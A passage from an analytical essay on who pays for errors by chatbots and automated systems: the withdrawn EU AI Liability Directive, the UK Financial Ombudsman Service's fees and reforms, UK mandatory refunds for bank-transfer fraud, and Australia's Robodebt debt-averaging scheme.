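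The proposed AI Liability Directive could have helped some of these claimants by making fault and causation easier to prove in national courts. Courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and, in certain conditions, presumed that a provider's fault had caused the harm. Disclosure would matter to a customer in a dispute like Moffatt's because the company holds the test results and conversation logs. The proposal would not have required companies to pay regardless of fault, and examining a technical file would still not have been worth the cost for a C$900 claim.

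The European Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in February 2025, and the formal notice appeared on 6 October, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records. The Commission had concluded that governments were unlikely to agree on it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. EU product liability law therefore gives the deployer little new reason to test for chatbot errors that cost a customer only money. The deployer's liability for such errors depends mostly on national law and on whether the customer has a cheap way to complain.

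## The Financial Ombudsman Service in the United Kingdom

The Financial Ombudsman Service, which the UK Parliament created under a 2000 law, decides disputes between financial firms, such as banks, insurers and lenders, and their customers. Customers pay nothing and need no lawyer. The firm pays a fee for each case, usually even when it wins, and a complaint can cost it far more than the customer lost. The service took on 214,872 new cases in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026).

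### How a complaint proceeds

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that sending money abroad is free, and the bank then charges her £100. She must first complain to the bank. Under the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator, a firm usually has eight weeks to send its final response, or 15 working days for most complaints about payments. If the bank rejects her complaint or misses the deadline, she can take it to the ombudsman service, normally within six months of the final response.

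An investigator collects evidence from both sides and gives an initial assessment. If the customer and the bank both accept it, the case ends. Otherwise either can ask an ombudsman for a final decision, which binds both sides if the customer accepts it. If she rejects it, neither side is bound and she can still sue. The bank cannot reject the decision or appeal simply because it disagrees, but it can ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful.

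In 2025/26 an ombudsman could award up to £445,000 for recent events, and the FCA raised the limit in April 2026. Few chatbot errors will cause losses close to that limit. Speed matters more than the limit to someone who has lost £100. The service resolved 77% of cases within six months in 2025/26, excluding complaints about commission on car loans, many of which had to wait for court rulings and the regulator.

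### The "fair and reasonable" test

An ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case. The FCA's rules require the ombudsman to consider the law, regulators' rules and guidance, codes of practice and, where appropriate, good industry practice. A negligence claim like Moffatt's against Air Canada depends more narrowly on whether the firm's carelessness caused the loss. An ombudsman can uphold a complaint that might fail in court.

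An ombudsman's remedies also differ from a court's. An ombudsman can add money for distress and inconvenience, which a court would rarely do in a dispute over a bank charge, but cannot award damages for the pain of a physical injury or give a binding declaration of what a contract means. An ombudsman may also refer a case to the courts if it raises a new legal question. The first dispute over whether a chatbot's promise forms a contract could raise such a question.

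For a plain misstatement, the test probably works much like strict liability. Even if the bank showed that it had tested its chatbot on a thousand questions, the customer would still have lost £100 by relying on a wrong answer, and leaving her with that loss seems unfair. The usual remedy puts customers in the position they would have been in if the answer had been correct. She would therefore get the £100 back if she could have sent the money free of charge another way, but perhaps not if she would have paid the charge anyway.

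Evidence of care matters more when a firm uses an AI system to make a judgement. Lenders are entitled to refuse people, so a refusal is not in itself an error, and the ombudsman has to ask how the lender reached its decision. The lender can explain this if it kept the data it used, its test results and a note of any human review, but if it kept only the score it will struggle to show that it treated the applicant fairly.

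### What a complaint costs the firm

Since 1 April 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) has charged firms £680 a case and given each firm an allowance of £2,000 a year towards these fees. A firm therefore pays nothing for its first two cases, £40 for the third and the full fee from the fourth. The allowance replaced three free cases, after which firms paid £650 a case, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026).

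A firm normally pays the full £680 fee even when the complaint against it fails. The exception is a failed complaint brought by a professional representative, such as a claims management company, which handles complaints for a share of the award. The firm then pays £500 and the representative £260, compared with £680 and £80 if the complaint succeeds. According to a press release from the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), customers won 31% of cases between October and December 2025, excluding those about car-loan commission. Most of the cases that firms paid for were therefore ones the customer did not win.

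Even this fee does not cover the full cost of a case, which was £1,174 in 2025/26. Firms also pay a compulsory levy, set at £86 million in total for 2026/27, whether or not anyone complains about them, so careful firms pay part of the cost of complaints about careless ones.

The fee can change the arithmetic of testing dramatically. In the earlier chatbot example, tests costing £200,000 a year prevented 5,000 errors of £100 each, which put the break-even claim rate at 40%. Now suppose that the company is a financial firm, that every claim reaches the ombudsman, and that each one costs the firm £100 in redress plus the old £650 fee. The break-even claim rate becomes:

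*q* × 5,000 × (£100 + £650) = £200,000, so *q* ≈ 5.3%

At the current fee of £680 it is about 5.1%. One complaint for every twenty errors would be enough to justify the tests.

This is an upper bound on the fee's effect, because the fee applies only to complaints that customers take to the ombudsman. A bank that knows its chatbot was wrong can refund £100 at once and avoid paying £780 later. The table shows how the threshold rises as fewer claims reach the ombudsman. It assumes the firm eventually pays £100 on every claim, and it ignores the £2,000 allowance, which is tiny for a firm with thousands of complaints.

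| Share of claims that reach the ombudsman | Average cost per claim | Claim rate above which testing pays |
|---|---|---|
| All | £780 | 5.1% |
| Half | £440 | 9.1% |
| One in four | £270 | 14.8% |
| One in ten | £168 | 23.8% |
| None | £100 | 40% |

A bank that considers only its costs would settle nearly every valid small complaint, which puts it at the bottom of the table. The fee would then mainly benefit customers who complain, by making it expensive for the bank to reject their valid complaints. The fee still gives the bank some reason to test. If the bank could safely reject half of all claims, the threshold would be 80%, as in the earlier example, and the threat of the fee brings it back down to 40%.

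The fee also gives firms a reason to reduce complaints, whether or not they reduce errors. A bank can cut its fees by testing its chatbot, by compensating customers who have no good case, or by making it tedious to complain. Testing does not prevent complaints from customers who got the right answer from the chatbot. Because the fee is flat, it matters most for small losses. It is nearly seven times a £100 loss but only 7% of a £10,000 loss.

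The fee a firm pays for each case may soon depend on how far the case goes. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Differentiated case fee consultation* (2025) set out two options, a fee that varied by stage and a fee that varied by outcome. Respondents widely supported the first. The service planned to propose fees for each stage in its budget consultation for 2027/28, which it published on 2 December 2026, as Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026) reported. A low fee for early settlement would give firms a reason to concede sooner. It would also make each chatbot error cheaper for the firm, which could wait to see who goes to the ombudsman and then settle at the lower fee.

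### Very few complaints about AI

In January 2026 the FCA opened the Mills Review, an inquiry led by its executive director Sheldon Mills into how AI could change consumer finance by 2030 and beyond. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the review in February that it was receiving "very few complaints about a firm's use of AI", but gave no number. It also cited a Bank of England and FCA survey in which about three-quarters of UK firms were using AI. Complaints about firms' AI were still low in late March, according to *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* by Harris (2026), the service's chief operating officer.

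One explanation for the low number is that AI systems in finance have caused few errors that cost customers money. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) found that firms have mostly used AI for specific tasks and kept people involved. An employee who checks a draft letter can catch a mistake before the customer sees it. This probably explains part of the low number, but it becomes less persuasive as firms let AI systems act with less supervision, which the review reported they were already starting to do.

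Customers may also fail to notice errors or to connect them with AI. The ombudsman service worried that automated triage, in which software sorts customers' messages and decides which are urgent, could filter out people with complicated or unusual problems. If the software leaves a message in the wrong queue for three weeks, the customer knows only that the bank was slow to reply.

The third possibility is that complaints about AI are already in the service's figures under other names. The service publishes its figures by product, such as current accounts or car insurance, and by issue, such as delay. Nearly a third of its 45,417 new insurance cases in 2025/26, or about 14,000, were about a declined claim. If an AI system had contributed to an illustrative 2% of those refusals, that category alone would include about 280 such cases, and the customers would have had no reason to mention AI.

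Errors can also be lost before the service assesses them. Firms settle some complaints themselves, and the fee encourages them to. Only 54% of the public had heard of the service in 2025/26. More than 10% of the cases it resolved in 2024/25 ended before a first assessment because the customer withdrew or stopped replying.

Hidden labels and unnoticed errors seem the most likely explanations for much of the gap, because many firms use AI and their customers can see little of it. The number of complaints is in any case poor evidence that the systems are reliable. Researchers could learn more by searching the service's published final decisions for automated refusals, fraud blocks and chatbot answers, although this would miss the cases that investigators settle. It would be better still to sample declined insurance claims and ask each insurer whether software had influenced the refusal.

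The service's requests to the Mills Review would make such a check possible. It wanted the FCA to expect firms to give both the ombudsman and the customer a clear account of how AI contributed to an outcome, and to explain how the decision fitted rules such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It also asked for clarity on what records firms should keep, how customers can reach a human, and how to handle disputes in which no person took part, such as when a customer's AI agent deals directly with a firm's chatbot. The service thought firms using automated triage should have to show that it identifies vulnerable customers.

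Such records would help customers prove their cases and help ombudsmen label them. They would also help the deployer, because a bank that can list every decision a faulty model contributed to can correct them all after the first complaint, instead of waiting for other affected customers to complain.

The ombudsman usually cannot help a customer who follows bad financial advice from a general chatbot, because the company behind it is not a regulated financial firm. About 26% of UK adults trust such tools for financial advice, according to Mills, and few realise that the formal routes to redress will not apply.

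### Complaints written with AI

AI has had a more visible effect on how people complain. The service examined a small sample of customers' replies to initial assessments and estimated that AI had contributed to up to 35% of them. Some replies were clearer as a result, and Harris noted that AI can help people who struggle with writing or English. Others were long and incoherent, or cited laws and ombudsman decisions that do not exist.

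Staff have to check all of it. Some professional representatives responded to a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages containing many errors. The Financial Ombudsman Service also found that, in some types of case, people who relied heavily on AI took more entrenched positions and more often asked for an ombudsman's final decision. Firms receive similar letters, which slow their replies, but the service understood that this was not yet a serious operational problem for them.

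These letters could strengthen the incentive to test, because people are more likely to complain about £100 if writing the complaint takes two minutes. If the claim rate in the chatbot example rose from 3% to 6% and every claim reached the ombudsman, testing would become profitable. But a firm pays the same fee for a baseless complaint as for a valid one. A bank that receives hundreds of AI-written complaints about charges it explained correctly may spend its money on lawyers and faster settlements instead of testing, because a better chatbot would not have prevented those complaints.

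Complaint numbers have recently exceeded forecasts. The service expected 199,000 new complaints in 2026/27 and received 110,500 in the first six months, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026). It is unclear how much AI contributed. Fraud and scams were the main cause of the rise between April and June, according to International Adviser's *FOS sees slight uptick in complaints in second quarter*.

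### The 2026 reforms

Financial firms have long complained that the fair and reasonable test is unpredictable. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) announced changes from 1 October 2026, including an amended rule that ombudsmen apply the standards in force at the time of the event complained about. The service regards this as a clarification and applies it to complaints already under way. AI testing methods change every few months, so the choice of which date's standards to apply could decide a case. If a bank's chatbot gave a wrong answer in 2024, the bank can expect an ombudsman to judge it by what banks reasonably did in 2024.

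The service had also consulted on removing "good industry practice" from the list of things an ombudsman considers. Consumer groups objected, and the service kept the phrase while Parliament considered the wider test. Keeping it matters for AI because industry practice may develop well before the FCA writes detailed rules. If most banks start testing their chatbots against their own price lists every night, an ombudsman can ask why one bank did not.

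Other changes widened the service's power to dismiss a complaint without deciding it, so that it can now do so if the firm has already reviewed the matter in accordance with the regulator's standards. This ground does not cover reviews that firms set up on their own initiative. A bank that finds a fault in its chatbot and designs its own refund programme therefore cannot use the programme to have customers' complaints dismissed on this ground. The service dismissed only about 1,000 of the more than 225,000 complaints it resolved in 2024/25.

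The service plans to add a registration stage later, at which staff would check that a case is ready to investigate, and it chose fraud and scam cases for a first trial in October. Cases that arrive without key information take over three weeks longer to reach a first assessment. But about a quarter of people in a YouGov survey said that earlier requests for information could make them less likely to pursue a complaint. Even one extra form may deter someone whose complaint is about a £100 error.

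The Financial Services and Markets Bill, introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, would require the ombudsman to find that a firm had acted fairly and reasonably if it had met its obligations under the relevant FCA rules, as the FCA intended them. If a rule was ambiguous, the ombudsman would have to ask the FCA how to interpret it. The bill would also bar most complaints brought more than ten years after the event. This would rarely affect customers who used a chatbot, but could affect someone who discovers late in life that software had miscalculated their pension.

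Under the bill, evidence of care would help a deployer more than it does now. A bank could defend itself against a complaint about a wrong answer by showing that it had tested and monitored its chatbot as the rules required, much as the Chinese company did in Hangzhou. As under any fault rule, firms would have little legal reason to exceed the FCA's standard, so it would be very important what that standard required. The Consumer Duty describes the results firms should aim for but does not specify an acceptable error rate for a chatbot, so the first disputes may be about what counts as compliance.

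The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published on 6 July 2026, concluded that the overall framework "remains sound" and did not propose a new rulebook. Mills found that the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm, still applies to AI, but warned that accountability becomes harder to trace as models change and firms depend more on outside suppliers. Of the review's seven priority recommendations, the closest to the ombudsman's concerns is to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt regulatory frameworks. The recommendations do not bind the FCA, whose board and executives decide what to do with them.

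Within three to six months, the FCA would review which activities it regulates, and lawyers expected it to publish examples of good and poor practice before the end of the year, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. Those examples could improve testing more than the review itself. If they describe how a firm should test a chatbot and what it should record, ombudsmen will be able to compare a firm's practice with specific examples.

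### Whether fees and complaint data change conduct

The clearest evidence that fees change behaviour comes from professional representatives. In April 2025 the service began charging them up to £250 a case after their first ten each year. They withdrew or abandoned more than a third of their complaints in 2024/25, but only 19% between April and December 2025. They brought 152,772 cases in 2024/25 and 51,253 the year after. The FCA's plan for a separate scheme for car-loan commission complaints accounts for some of that fall, but complaints about unaffordable lending, which the plan did not cover, also fell by about two-thirds.

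A charge of a few hundred pounds a case apparently made these companies more selective, and it also makes them unlikely to take up complaints about small AI errors. A representative can take up to 30% of an award, or £30 on a £100 error, and now pays £80 even when it wins. At that rate, the award has to exceed about £267 to cover the fee. Representatives are well placed to notice when hundreds of customers have received the same wrong answer, so pricing them out of small cases may leave some widespread errors undiscovered.

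There is less evidence about the firms themselves. Complaint data can reveal a change at a single company. Complaints about business current accounts rose from about 2,100 to 2,800 in 2025/26, and the service attributed this largely to one large bank that had changed what it offered. The data might reveal a bank's bad chatbot in the same way, but only after hundreds of customers had complained.

It is harder to show that firms then improve. Fraud and scam cases fell by 14% in 2025/26, partly because new refund rules led banks to repay more victims directly, but that reflects a change in who pays. *FOS believes it is still 'too soon' to judge Consumer Duty impact* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the service told members of the House of Lords it was too early to say whether the Consumer Duty, which applied to products on sale from July 2023, had reduced complaints about home and travel insurance.

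Some firms do not learn even from repeated decisions. In timeshare disputes, the Financial Ombudsman Service worked with firms and representatives to get them to follow its established approach, and referred those that failed to learn from its decisions to their regulators. A timeshare dispute can involve many thousands of pounds, so a firm may think it worth paying £680 for each customer who persists if it hopes that others will give up.

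## Mandatory refunds for bank-transfer fraud in the United Kingdom

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into sending money. The industry calls this authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the customer authorises the payment. A buyer might transfer £600 for a phone that does not exist, or a pensioner might move savings to a "safe account" after a call from someone posing as the bank.

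Banks rely heavily on automated systems to spot such payments. One bank told interviewers for Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) that it used 33 AI-driven models to combat fraud. The error here is a failure to catch a criminal, whereas the Air Canada chatbot gave a customer false information. The case is useful because the cost of missed fraud moved to the banks on a known date, and figures for losses, refunds and monitoring are available from before and after that date. Seers reported for Reuters that the UK was still the only country to require these refunds in June 2026.

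### The refund rule

The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities. It covers payments between UK accounts through Faster Payments, which carries most everyday transfers, and CHAPS, which carries large ones. It excludes international payments, payments for unlawful purposes, ordinary disputes with a genuine seller, and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or other accounts that the customer controls.

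The customer's bank must pay the refund within five business days. It can pause this period to gather information, but must close the claim by the end of the 35th business day. It may deduct an excess of up to £100 and need not refund more than £85,000 per claim. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) originally planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. The lower cap still covers more than 99% of eligible claims in full.

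A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent in ignoring a clear warning, reporting the scam late, not answering reasonable questions or not agreeing to a police report. Customers must claim within 13 months of the last payment. The bank cannot apply the negligence exception or the excess to a customer whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. Customers can take a refusal to the ombudsman.

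There is no matching exception for a bank that monitored payments carefully, so up to the cap the rule works much like strict liability.

### Dividing the cost between two banks

Two banks have a chance to catch each fraud. The sending bank can see that a payment is unusual for its customer. The receiving bank can see that a new account is taking in money from strangers and passing it straight on. Criminals use such accounts, called mule accounts, to move stolen money out of reach.

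Before the rule, a voluntary code introduced in 2019 made the sending bank pay for refunds if it had signed up. Members refunded 68% of the money their customers lost in 2023, while firms outside the code refunded 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. Receiving banks generally paid nothing, but the sending and receiving banks now each pay half of every refund. Ten firms had signed the code, whereas 60 refunded victims in the first three months of the new rule, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *The story so far*.

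The table shows roughly what a firm could expect to pay for missing a £1,000 scam. It uses the average refund rates for 2023 and assumes a full refund under the new rule.

| Firm's role in the payment | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sending firm in the voluntary code | £680 | £500 |
| Sending firm outside the code | £170 | £500 |
| Receiving firm | About £0 | £500 |

Every firm's incentive to check incoming money rose from almost nothing to £500. Code members had less incentive than before to check outgoing payments, a possibility Frontier Economics also noted.

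Splitting refunds equally between the two banks can deter them from taking worthwhile precautions. Suppose a check costs £600 and would stop a £1,000 fraud. Neither bank will pay for it alone, because each would save only £500. They could share the cost, but firms have struggled to cooperate even on sharing data about suspects. Firms told Frontier Economics that shared data becomes valuable only once most firms take part, and that attempts to make sharing compulsory had stalled. One small firm said that suspected criminals it had blocked came back using accounts at other firms.

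The sending bank decides whether to refund the customer, although the receiving bank pays half. Some firms and industry groups said that large banks were reluctant to investigate low-value cases that small receiving firms wanted to examine before paying. A large bank has little reason to investigate, since a quick refund pleases its own customer and the receiving firm covers half the cost.

Other companies that could stop a scam pay nothing towards refunds. About 66% of cases start online and 17% through phone networks, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). UK Finance represents the banks and wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute, so it has an interest in showing that scams start outside the banks. Even so, a social media company can remove a fake advert before any bank sees a payment, but the refund rule gives it no incentive to do so.

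### Losses and refunds before and after

The main sources differ on whether fraud fell. According to UK Finance, losses rose by 19% in 2025, the first full year of the rule.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | £459.7m | £484.0m | £576.4m |
| Cases | 232,427 | 231,474 | 248,070 |
| Returned to victims | £287.3m | £271.7m | £354.3m |
| Share returned | 62% | 56% | 61% |

These figures include international payments and larger businesses, which the rule does not cover. UK Finance also counts a scam when the bank closes the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the 2025 cases began before the rule took effect.

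Frontier Economics, which the PSR commissioned to evaluate the rule, dated each scam by the day of the payment instead. It collected data from 23 firms and compared April to December 2023 with the rule's first year. It treated the months between as a transition, because firms knew the final rules by December 2023 and could prepare. To make the periods comparable, it counted only losses that victims reported within six months. After allowing for a summer peak, it found that losses over Faster Payments were 21%, or £73 million a year, lower. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116.

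Late reporting explains only part of the disagreement. Excluding investment scams, UK Finance's figures for Faster Payments claims were still 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than two years earlier. Frontier Economics' own data, partly estimated and arranged by claim date, showed a 20% rise. UK Finance also recorded a 20% rise in 2025 in losses to purchase scams, which buyers usually notice quickly because their goods have not arrived.

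The improvement may have been fading by the end of the first year. Scam payments averaged 39,600 a month before the rule and 34,700 after it, but reached 44,600 in June 2025. Frontier Economics attributed the rise mainly to low-value purchase scams and to criminals splitting one theft into several payments, which may help them avoid alerts triggered by large transfers.

The evidence on refunds is clearer. Frontier Economics found that firms refunded 65% of losses after the rule took effect, up from 54% before. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) puts the share at 88%, or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026, but that excludes claims that firms judged ineligible. Customers made about 438,300 claims in that period, of which 301,500 were in scope. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days.

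Refunds still depend heavily on the bank. Former code members refunded between 48% and 94% of losses, and other firms between 21% and 45%. Some of this variation reflects differences in the scams customers fell for and in how firms recorded them. But firms also judge customers differently. One rejected more than a quarter of claims for lack of caution, while others rejected none for that reason, and firms considered between 2% and 38% of their claimants vulnerable.

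### What banks changed

Most firms said they had strengthened their controls since April 2023. Of the 23 firms, 20 reported more in-house monitoring of outgoing payments, about 15 had changed their warnings and eight had introduced holds on risky payments. On the receiving side, firms added systems to detect mule accounts, froze suspicious money sooner and used machine learning to screen people opening accounts.

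The clearest link between the rule and new controls comes from a firm outside the old code. It had expected its fraud losses to rise to £15–20 million a year, so its chief executive led a review of its controls. The firm added machine-learning models, a system for holding suspicious payments while staff investigated, and better monitoring of incoming money. It called its financial exposure "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were about 50% below its forecast, although a forecast made before a new rule is a weak baseline.

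A large code member said that it had already planned most of its work on outgoing payments, and that the equal split had mattered more for incoming money, where it strengthened the case for a new detection system. This account fits the incentives in the table above, as does the use of payment delays. Six of the 12 firms outside the code had introduced or changed such delays, compared with two of the 11 inside it. But the overall difference was small. Firms outside the code reported about eight significant increases in activity each, and code members about seven.

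The PSR's policies led firms to spend an estimated £31–42 million a year more on preventing fraud. If that spending produced the whole £73 million fall in losses, its benefit to society exceeded its cost. Whether the industry recovered the cost depended on the share of losses it refunded. At the old refund rate of 54%, it would have saved £39 million in refunds, which might not have covered the cost. At 65%, it saved £47 million, which was more than the cost. A firm that refunded only 17% of losses would have had far less reason to spend the money.

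### How much of the fall the rule explains

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. It looked at whether the firms that stood to lose the most money under the rule reduced fraud the most. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by between 52% and 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut them by more than 23%. Outgoing fraud showed a similar pattern.

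This supports the incentive explanation but does not prove it. Firms with unusually high fraud in 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway. A gang that finds a weakness at one bank can push up that bank's fraud rate for a few months, until the bank fixes the weakness or the gang moves on. Firms with poor controls also had the most room to improve, and several said that criminals' growing sophistication had prompted them to act.

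Other measures ran alongside the refund rule. More firms had to offer Confirmation of Payee, which checks whether the name a customer enters matches the account, although the largest banks had used it since 2020. From 30 October 2024, a new law let banks hold suspicious payments for longer. Some types of scam were already declining before the rule existed. According to UK Finance, losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £78.9 million in 2023, and then to £55.5 million in 2025.

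The PSR had also begun publishing fraud and refund figures for the largest banks in October 2023. Publication seems to have had little effect, and it mattered less to these firms than having to pay refunds. Most of Frontier Economics' interviewees needed prompting to discuss the figures, and customers did not noticeably leave the worst performers.

Some fraud probably moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from personal accounts to international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, and the main figures already include many of them.

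The rise in international scams could cancel the gain. Frontier Economics subtracted £44–56 million in extra costs for firms, including administration, from the £73 million fall, which left a benefit of £17–29 million a year. It then added £18 million for scams that the rule had probably prevented but that take longer to come to light, and subtracted the whole £39 million rise in international scams. This gave a result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. It still thought a net benefit was likely, because fraud might have grown without the rule.

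The rule probably made firms monitor payments more closely, especially incoming ones. The size of its effect on total fraud is much less certain.

### Whether customers became less careful

Refunds could reduce moral hazard among banks but create it among customers. The PSR sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious, since firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. This is weak evidence, because gross negligence is a high standard and firms said the exception for it was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless.

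Better evidence comes from a January 2025 survey, in which only 24% of consumers knew about the policy. People are unlikely to take more risks because of a refund they have never heard of, though this could change as awareness grows. Some firms suspected that more customers were inventing scams to claim refunds, but they rejected only 0.2% of claims for that reason.

The same survey found that only about half of victims sought a refund. If more people knew about refunds, more victims could claim them, which would give banks a stronger reason to prevent fraud, even if some customers became less careful.

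### False alarms

A bank can catch more fraud by stopping more payments, but most of the payments it stops may be legitimate. After the refund rule took effect, about 90 in every million Faster Payments were scams. If a new filter stopped half of those scams but also one in every thousand legitimate payments, it would stop 45 scams and about 1,000 legitimate payments for every million payments made.

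At the average scam payment of £749, the filter would prevent about £33,700 of losses, half of which the sending bank would otherwise have refunded. If each stopped payment cost £10 to check, the bank would spend £10,450 to save about £16,850. If each delay also cost an honest customer £25 in time and trouble, the total cost would be £35,450, more than the fraud prevented. The bank would still have a reason to install the filter, because its customers would bear £25,000 of that cost.

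Frontier Economics found that controls had made some payments harder, mainly risky ones such as transfers abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. It found no sign that people were using Faster Payments less. Total use is a poor measure of false alarms, though, because a customer whose deposit on a flat is wrongly delayed by a day will probably keep using bank transfers.

In 2025, one firm increased its weekly fraud alerts by 207% and the value of fraud it prevented by 193%, so each alert prevented slightly less fraud on average than before. The firm did not report what share of the alerts concerned honest payments. Before the rule, the PSR estimated that delays and extra checks would cost consumers £6–25 million a year. The upper figure would offset most of the £17–29 million benefit, but Frontier Economics did not estimate the actual cost.

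Stricter account checks can do more lasting harm than a delayed payment. Some firms froze the accounts of people who may not have known they were handling stolen money, and others rejected applicants they considered too risky. The refund rule makes a bank pay for accepting a criminal as a customer but not for excluding an honest one. The PSR planned to consult formally in December 2026 on changes to the policy, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

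## Public compensation for automated benefit errors in Australia and the Netherlands

When a government agency wrongly demands money from people on benefits, taxpayers fund the compensation and the officials responsible usually pay nothing, whereas a UK bank that misses a fraud pays its share of the refund from its own profits. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme used an unlawful calculation to claim debts from about 433,000 people. In the Netherlands, the tax authority pushed thousands of families into debt by reclaiming childcare benefits, and it used a risk-scoring model to help choose which parents to check.

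Robodebt used fixed rules written by people, so it made the same mistake in every case of the same kind, while the Dutch model learned from data on earlier applications. Most people would not call Robodebt AI today, but it is the best-documented case of how a public agency behaves when its automated decisions are wrong and someone else will pay for the errors.

### How averaging produced false debts

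Australian unemployment benefits depend on what recipients earn each fortnight. The Department of Human Services had recipients' fortnightly earnings reports, and the tax office could supply their annual earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Robodebt divided the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with each report. If the average was higher, the person was asked to explain the difference, and the department demanded money back from anyone who could not.

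Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total. She then has no work for 13 fortnights, claims benefits and truthfully reports earning nothing. Averaging spreads her income over the whole year, so the system treats her as earning A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work. If each dollar of earnings above A$100 reduces the benefit by 50 cents (an illustrative rule), the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing. Until early 2017 the system could also add a 10% recovery fee automatically, which would bring her bill to A$6,435.

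Averaging earnings was often badly inaccurate for the many people on benefits who move in and out of casual work. It did no harm to people with steady earnings, and it occasionally favoured people whose earnings varied.

Before Robodebt, the department found about 300,000 differences a year between the two sets of records and investigated the 20,000 that looked most serious. Its staff could use legal powers to get wage records from employers. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, reported that the department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, almost 40 times as many. This was possible because the department stopped asking employers for records and left people to find their own payslips, some of them from 2010. The department was plainly the cheapest cost avoider in Calabresi's sense, but it shifted the work to the people who were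 least able to do it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The unlawful debts totalled at least A$1.763 billion, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement. The government collected about A$751 million of that from 381,000 people.

The department could have exposed the fault with a simple test. It had years of completed investigations in which staff had seen real wage records, and it could have run the averaging rule on a few hundred of them and counted the wrong debts. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had also warned it in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

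### Why the department continued

Ministers wanted savings, and the package that included Robodebt was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The March 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention income averaging and falsely stated that how officials assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

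In the chatbot example, an error cost the company money whenever a customer claimed. A false benefit debt brings money in, and it goes on looking like a saving until someone challenges it. If *D* is the average false debt, *q* the share of people who challenge successfully, and *k* the extra amount the agency pays on each successful challenge besides giving up the debt, false debts stop being profitable only when

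*qk* = (1 − *q*)*D*

With debts of A$2,000 and a claim rate of 5%, *k* would have to be A$38,000.

Very few people challenged their debts. Shorten, in *Don’t feel sorry for politicians & bureaucrats who facilitated unlawful robodebt scheme*, counts 19,780 internal reviews and 4,339 appeals to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Even if every review came from a different person, fewer than 5% of those affected asked for one, and about 1% went to the tribunal. Shorten is not neutral, as he was a minister in the government that replaced the one behind the scheme, but his figures are useful.

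The tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the department kept using it for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that the agency tell senior officials about significant tribunal decisions and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

Legal pressure led the Australian government to stop raising debts from averages alone. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The government announced the change on 19 November, and lawyers filed a class action the same day. On 27 November the Federal Court made orders in favour of another claimant, Deanna Amato, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2021). In May 2020 the government said it would cancel the debts it had already raised this way and repay what it had collected.

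### The Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry

Australia could have stopped the robodebt scheme almost three years earlier than it did. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies. It can recommend changes but cannot order compensation, and unlike British banks, which pay their ombudsman a fee for each case, the agencies pay no such fee. A sharp rise in complaints prompted it to open an inquiry in January 2017, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). The Ombudsman told parliament that it had received 331 complaints in the five months to March 2017, a small number given that the system had sent debt notices to 126,571 people in 2016.

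Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, published the findings in April. He criticised poor staff training, too little testing with customers and staff, and letters that left out the helpline number. The department accepted all eight of his recommendations. On the central point, he was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision.

Following the rules of a calculation is a very weak standard of accuracy. The department did not know what people had earned each fortnight, which determined the debt, so it could apply the rules perfectly and still demand A$5,850 from someone who owed nothing.

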